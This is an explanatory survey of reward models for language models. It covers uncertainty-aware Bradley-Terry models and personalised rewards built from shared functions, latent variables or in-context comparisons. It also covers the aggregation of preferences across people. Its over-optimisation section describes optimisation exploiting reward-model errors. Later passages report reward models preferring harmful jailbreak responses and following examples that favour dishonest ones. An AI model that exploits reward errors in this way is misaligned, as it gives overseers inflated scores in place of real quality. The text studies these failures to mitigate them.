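Some reward models, such as the one in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. To compare two answers, that model subtracts one mean from the other, adds the two variances and averages the logistic formula over the resulting Gaussian. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) uses a similar model to train a system that suggests questions to chatbot users. Training favours suggestions with a high mean and a low predicted uncertainty.

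This variance usually describes how noisy people's choices about an answer are, or how much people disagree, so unlike the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, it doesn't shrink as more data arrive. The network also gives only a point estimate of it, which isn't guaranteed to be high for an unfamiliar answer.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out the further difficulty that comparisons can't determine the overall scale of the means and standard deviations. A standard Bradley-Terry model sets the scale by fixing the noise, but here the network learns the noise too.

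They solve this by adding two labels for each answer, which show whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds them with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.50. Its mean quality is then 1, because it has an even chance of exceeding 1. The probability of 0.84 places 0 one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is also 1.

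Fang and colleagues report better predictions on four data sets with substantial disagreement, and better language models after training. The labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. They contain extra information about quality as well as scale, which may explain some of the improvement. The benefit of predicting a variance is less clear without such labels. Fang and colleagues report that an earlier model of this kind by Frick (2025) performed only about as well as a standard Bradley-Terry model.

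### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a program raises the learned reward in ways that lower true quality. It can happen even if the reward model is accurate on most answers, because the program searches for the answers with the highest rewards, and some of those rewards are high by mistake.

Suppose that a language model writes N answers and a program picks the one with the highest learned reward. For 99% of answers, the learned reward equals the true quality, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% are unusual answers with a true quality of −2, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. The table shows what happens on average:

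| Number of answers | Learned reward of the pick | True quality of the pick | Chance that the pick is unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | −1.5 | 91% |

The learned reward keeps rising, while true quality rises at first and then falls. If the model accurately estimated the standard deviation of its errors on unusual answers, the program could subtract twice that amount from the reward. With 10,000 answers, the chance of picking an unusual one would then be below 1%, and the average true quality would be about 3.8. The penalty would have no effect if the model estimated the same standard deviation for unusual answers as for the rest. It can also do harm, because it lowers the reward for good answers that are unusual.

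Some evidence suggests that the approach works on real language models. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applied the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters to estimate uncertainty, then used that uncertainty when picking the best of several answers. This reduced over-optimisation more than ensembles did, and both did better than a point estimate. In reinforcement learning, the Bayesian reward model also led to the highest true quality, provided there was no separate penalty for moving away from the original language model. Another reward model scored "true quality" in these tests, so the results don't show directly that people would prefer the answers.

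*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) builds on this work with a model that infers a posterior over rewards from a few example comparisons.

Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that ensembles reduce the exploitation of errors in a reward model but do not eliminate it. One reason is that networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistakes, so they may agree and still be wrong. Using uncertainty to choose comparisons has also had mixed results. Cercola and colleagues recall that in the original work on neural reward models for reinforcement learning, asking about the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most made performance worse in some tasks. *RewardUQ* did not test its methods in training, so its rankings may not predict which would best limit over-optimisation.

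Uncertainty estimates are of little help when the comparisons are misleading. If people often choose confident or well-formatted answers over more accurate ones, more data of the same sort will reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting its bias toward style. Xu and colleagues report that one of the best reward models available in 2025 was right on only 46.6% of the hardest pairs in a benchmark that tests whether models can judge content regardless of style, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A Gaussian process trained on the same comparisons would learn the same bias while its variance shrank.

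## Reward models adapted to individual people

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model to them. If answer a is chosen over answer b in 60% of comparisons, a pooled Bradley-Terry model learns a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, a mild preference for a. The model would learn the same difference whether everyone was nearly indifferent and picked a six times in ten, or 60% of people firmly preferred a and 40% firmly preferred b. Distinguishing the two populations requires a record of who made each comparison.

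*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a game in which a program chooses an answer for a random user. If everyone is nearly indifferent, the program can match the user's choice only 60% of the time, even if it knows who the user is. If everyone has a firm preference, a program that always chooses the more popular answer pleases 60% of users, while one that knows the user can please them all.

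### What a pooled model learns

A person's identity is an example of hidden context, information that affects people's answers but is not an input to the model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks items by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that equals an item's average share of wins against the other items. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally many comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each item any reward.

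Without a penalty on large rewards, minimizing the loss makes each item's expected number of wins under the fitted model equal its number of wins in the data. The expected number rises with the item's reward, so an item with more wins must have a higher reward.

A reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons can put the majority's favourite in second place. Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers in the order a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. Answer a wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Answer b wins 40% of its comparisons with a and all of them with c, so its average is 70%, compared with 60% for a. The pooled model assigns rewards of 1.55 to b, 1.24 to a and 0 to c. If c were not in the data, a would come first.

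People can also gain by answering dishonestly. If the 60% whose favourite is a claimed to prefer c to b, b's average would fall to 40% and a would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. These users prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so including it is better on average, but the pooled model learns a reward difference of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 in favour of leaving it out.

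No other method could recover the average from these comparisons, because everyone would give the same answers even if the information raised low-income users' utility by only 1, which would make the average effect −0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context do not, in general, determine how items rank by average utility. But a pooled model ranks them correctly if the differences between people act like independent noise with a similar distribution for every item.

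They also tested a case where the hidden context was which question people had answered. Half the comparisons showed which response was more helpful, and the other half showed which was less harmful. When tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful responses, a reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. Another model predicted a distribution of rewards for each response. Scoring responses by the bottom 1% of this distribution lowered its failure rate from 32% to 13% without making it worse at judging helpfulness. Such a model can detect disagreement, but it can't predict which response a particular person would prefer.

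### Shared reward functions with personal weights

Training a separate neural network for each person would take far too many answers. One common solution is a neural version of Houlsby and colleagues' mix of shared functions, in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of B reward functions. One network outputs all B rewards, and fitting has two stages:

1. Learn the network and the weights of many people together by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss.
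2. For a new person, keep the network fixed and fit only the B weights to her answers. This is a form of logistic regression, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes embeddings of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model and learns a linear map from these to the B rewards. It requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Barreto and colleagues train the whole network and do not restrict the weights.

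Both methods find a single best set of weights for a new person, whereas a Gaussian process would keep a posterior. Suppose one shared function rewards detail and the other rewards brevity. A detailed answer scores 2 points higher than a brief one on the first function and 2 points lower on the second. If a new person chooses the detailed answer once, the best-fitting weights in Bose and colleagues' version are 1 for detail and 0 for brevity. The model then predicts a 0.88 probability that she would choose it again. With a uniform prior on the weight for detail, averaging over the posterior gives 0.62. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) adds uncertainty to this design.

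Barreto and colleagues tested their model on 500 simulated people who had not contributed to the training data. Each liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten answers from a person, the model predicted about 70% of that person's other choices correctly, more than a pooled model did.

Refitting only the last layer of the pooled model to each person did no better than leaving the model unchanged. The researchers conclude that features learned without distinguishing between people don't capture how people differ. This would also be a problem for a Gaussian process whose kernel uses those features. But ten answers are very few to fit a whole layer, and Bose and colleagues did better with embeddings from a pooled model by fitting only a few weights per person.

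Barreto and colleagues also analysed how many people a developer should ask. For m people who each give n answers, the main term in their bound on the gap between training error and error on new people is proportional to

√( (V_within/n + V_between)/m )

Here V_within measures how much the loss varies between one person's answers, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies between people. More answers from the same people reduce only the V_within part. If both variances are 1, the term is about 2.3 times as large for 100 people with ten answers each as for 1,000 people with one answer each. But a small gap does not guarantee a good personal model. The shared functions depend on which preferences tend to occur together, and data with one answer per person can't show this.

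### A latent variable inferred from a few answers

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each person by a latent variable z, a list of numbers that a network infers from her answers. The method works as follows:

1. An encoder network reads a few comparisons that the person has answered (two to eight in the language experiments) and outputs a Gaussian distribution for z.
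2. The program draws a value of z from this distribution.
3. A second network takes z and an item's embedding and predicts the item's reward for that person.

Training maximises an evidence lower bound, with the same prior on z for everyone.

The prior on z corresponds to the shared prior in Birlutiu and colleagues' hierarchical model, and the encoder's output corresponds to a person's posterior after a few answers. That model requires a separate calculation for each person's posterior, while the trained encoder produces its output in one step. This makes adaptation fast, but the output may be far from the correct posterior for someone unlike the people in the training data.

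All the people in Poddar and colleagues' experiments were simulated. In one data set, one type of user always preferred the more helpful answer and the other type the more honest one, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the two types disagreed. A pooled model predicted 50% of the users' choices correctly, and the personal model 75%. If both types are equally common, no pooled model can do better than 50% on such pairs, so the size of the gain depends largely on how the researchers built the data. With four types, who still agreed on some pairs, the pooled model predicted 53% correctly and the personal model 61%.

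The personal model remained more accurate than the pooled one when a quarter of a new person's answers were wrong. In a simulated control task, choosing questions by their information gain about z halved the number needed to reach the same performance.

### Comparisons as context

A third design puts the answered comparisons directly into the input of a language model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* describes a network that reads N example comparisons and then outputs two numbers for each new response, a utility and a confidence score. For a pair of responses, the utility difference determines the expected probability μ that the first one wins. The confidence scores determine a concentration τ, and the model's distribution for the probability of a win is

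Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ)

When the mean μ is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.16 for a concentration of τ = 5 and 0.06 for τ = 50. Like a Gaussian process posterior, the distribution depends on the answers so far. However, training combines the fit to the answers with a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. The penalty has weight λ/N, where N is the number of examples, and the total loss is lowest when τ = 2 + N/λ. With λ = 0.1, this is 12 for one example and 162 for 16. This optimal τ does not depend on whether the new pair resembles the examples, so the concentration is a poor substitute for a Gaussian process's variance, which stays high for unfamiliar items.

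The experiments varied the standard of judgment and did not model individual people. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, while a pooled model reached 70.2%. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, the model's judgments followed that standard up to 89% of the time.

Some models instead turn a person's comparisons into a written description of her. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) does this with a fixed persona for each user. *P-GenRM* (2026) infers a persona and criteria (such as depth or openness) that can change with the situation. A person can read such a description and correct it, which is harder with a list of weights.

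### Accuracy on real and simulated people

The table compares personal models with pooled ones on people who were not in the training data. The exception is the latent-variable tests on simulated types, which used the same types in training and testing.

| Design | People in the test | Answers per person | Pooled model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared functions | 20 real people judging summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
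| Shared functions | 643 real chatbot users | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Shared functions | 1,000 simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Shared functions | 1,000 simulated, similar | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Latent variable | 2 simulated types | 2 to 8 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Latent variable | 4 simulated types | 2 to 8 | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Latent variable | 643 real chatbot users | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% |

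The results for shared functions and the last row come from Bose and colleagues. The chatbot users are from PRISM, a data set of conversations with participants from 75 countries. The latent-variable model was less accurate than the pooled model for new PRISM users, although it did slightly better for people in the training data. Its accuracy improved little as people gave more answers. Bose and colleagues ran this test to compare the latent-variable model with their own method, so independent tests would be useful.

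A gain of ten percentage points from about four answers is surprisingly large, and part of it could come from a better model of what everyone likes. Accuracy rose steadily as new people gave more answers, which suggests that the weights also captured individual preferences. On the summaries, the gain was 6.2 points when the shared functions were learned from 100 answers per person in the training data. With 150 answers, the gain was 2.4 points, because the pooled model improved more.

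Research in this area still often relies on simulated people. All three benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, use simulated preferences. Tests on real people can be selective. The benchmark in *SynthesizeMe!* includes 723 users from PRISM and only 131 of the 13,383 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its filter favours users whose data suit personalisation, so gains for typical users may be smaller than those measured on the benchmark.

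Personal information doesn't always make a reward model more accurate. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the choice of network affected accuracy on lifestyle questions more than adding user profiles did. Profiles lowered the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model with 3 billion parameters from 71.2% to 68.6%, and raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 57.5% to 60.3%.

### Matching people with language models

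Someone who wants a suitable chatbot could choose among existing language models instead of using a personal reward model. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* applies Chu and Ghahramani's model to a user's utility for each language model, with a kernel based on how similar the language models' capabilities are.

The user's utility also depends on hidden objectives, such as low cost or short answers. CUPID starts with a probability for each objective and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every comparison. In each round it proceeds as follows:

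1. For each language model, add a multiple of the standard deviation of its utility to the expected utility, and average over the objectives. This favours models that are promising or uncertain.
2. Subtract a penalty for expensive models, which grows if the program is spending its budget too quickly, and a smaller one for models it has used often.
3. Raise the scores of models that fit any written feedback, such as "I need a cheap model".
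4. Show the user responses from the two models with the highest scores and ask which she prefers.

The first test of CUPID consisted of 20 simulations with 25 models from OpenAI, in which a language model played the user. CUPID found a suitable model in all 20 runs, while a method adapted from the LMArena website found one in 13. Without written feedback, CUPID still succeeded in every run.

In a study, 51 real participants each used both methods without knowing which was which, then rated the two chosen models. CUPID's choices were cheaper, and people rated their quality as similar or better. Its advantage was larger when people had only a vague idea of what they wanted. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussian process, because CUPID also used written feedback and controlled its spending.

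This problem suits a Gaussian process because there are few items. Even with 125 language models, CUPID's own calculations took less than a second per round. The kernel does not use the content of the responses, so CUPID can't use a comparison to learn, for example, that the user disliked the tone of one answer.

### Comparing strength of preference between people

A personal model can tell a program what each person prefers, but a shared system needs one decision for everyone. Suppose that two people share a room. One prefers 20 degrees to 23 with a utility difference of 1, and the other prefers 23 to 20 with a difference of 2. Under the logistic formula, they would make these choices 73% and 88% of the time. Adding up their utilities favours 23 degrees, but this assumes that both people's answers are equally noisy. The table shows what happens if the second person is in fact more consistent:

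| Second person's noise, relative to the first's | Strength of her preference on the first person's scale | Temperature with the higher total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 23 |
| Half | 1 | Tie |
| A quarter | 0.5 | 20 |

All three rows fit the answers equally well, because choices depend only on the ratio of utility to noise. More comparisons therefore wouldn't put the two people on a common scale.

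Poddar and colleagues encountered this problem when training a program on many people's rewards. They replace each item's reward with the average probability that the person would prefer it to other items, so everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1. But averaging these scores over people gives the Borda count, the quantity by which a pooled model ranks items. Combining personal models this way therefore doesn't avoid the problems of pooling.

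Other scales also involve assumptions. Setting everyone's worst item to 0 and best item to 1 gives someone who hardly cares the same influence as someone whose health depends on the choice. Asking how long each person would wait for her preferred option provides a common unit, but waiting a minute may be harder for one person than for another.

How much influence strong preferences should have is also debatable. Borda count tends to give extreme utilities less weight than averaging utilities does. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this harms the low-income students in their example, but that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

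A developer also has to decide whose preferences count. Pooled training usually gives each comparison equal weight, so people who answer more questions have more influence. Bose and colleagues divide each person's loss by the number of answers that person gave, which gives each respondent equal weight when learning the shared functions. Neither rule includes people who gave no answers, even if the system's decisions affect them.

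### When to pool and when to personalise

Pooling many people's answers makes most sense when the right answer is the same for everyone. The truth of a medical claim doesn't depend on who is asking, so disagreement about it is mostly error, and averaging reduces that error. A personal model might learn someone's mistakes, or help a user who wants harmful advice. Barreto and colleagues show that when people have the same preferences, personal models can't improve the best achievable accuracy and may need more data to reach it. A pooled model can also serve someone who hasn't answered any questions.

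For matters of taste, more data can't correct a pooled model's main error. In an example from Barreto and colleagues, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the first answer disappoints 49% of people every time, and choosing at random in those proportions disappoints everyone about half the time. A personal model could give each person the answer they prefer. It could also give Pell Grant information to the students who need it without comparing their utilities with anyone else's.

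A reward model can combine shared weights with individual ones. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding features for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. A developer could give these features the same weights for everyone and let the other weights vary. A shared prior would keep a new person's individual weights close to the average until she had given enough answers. The developer would still have to decide which standards to fix for everyone, and people may disagree about that too.
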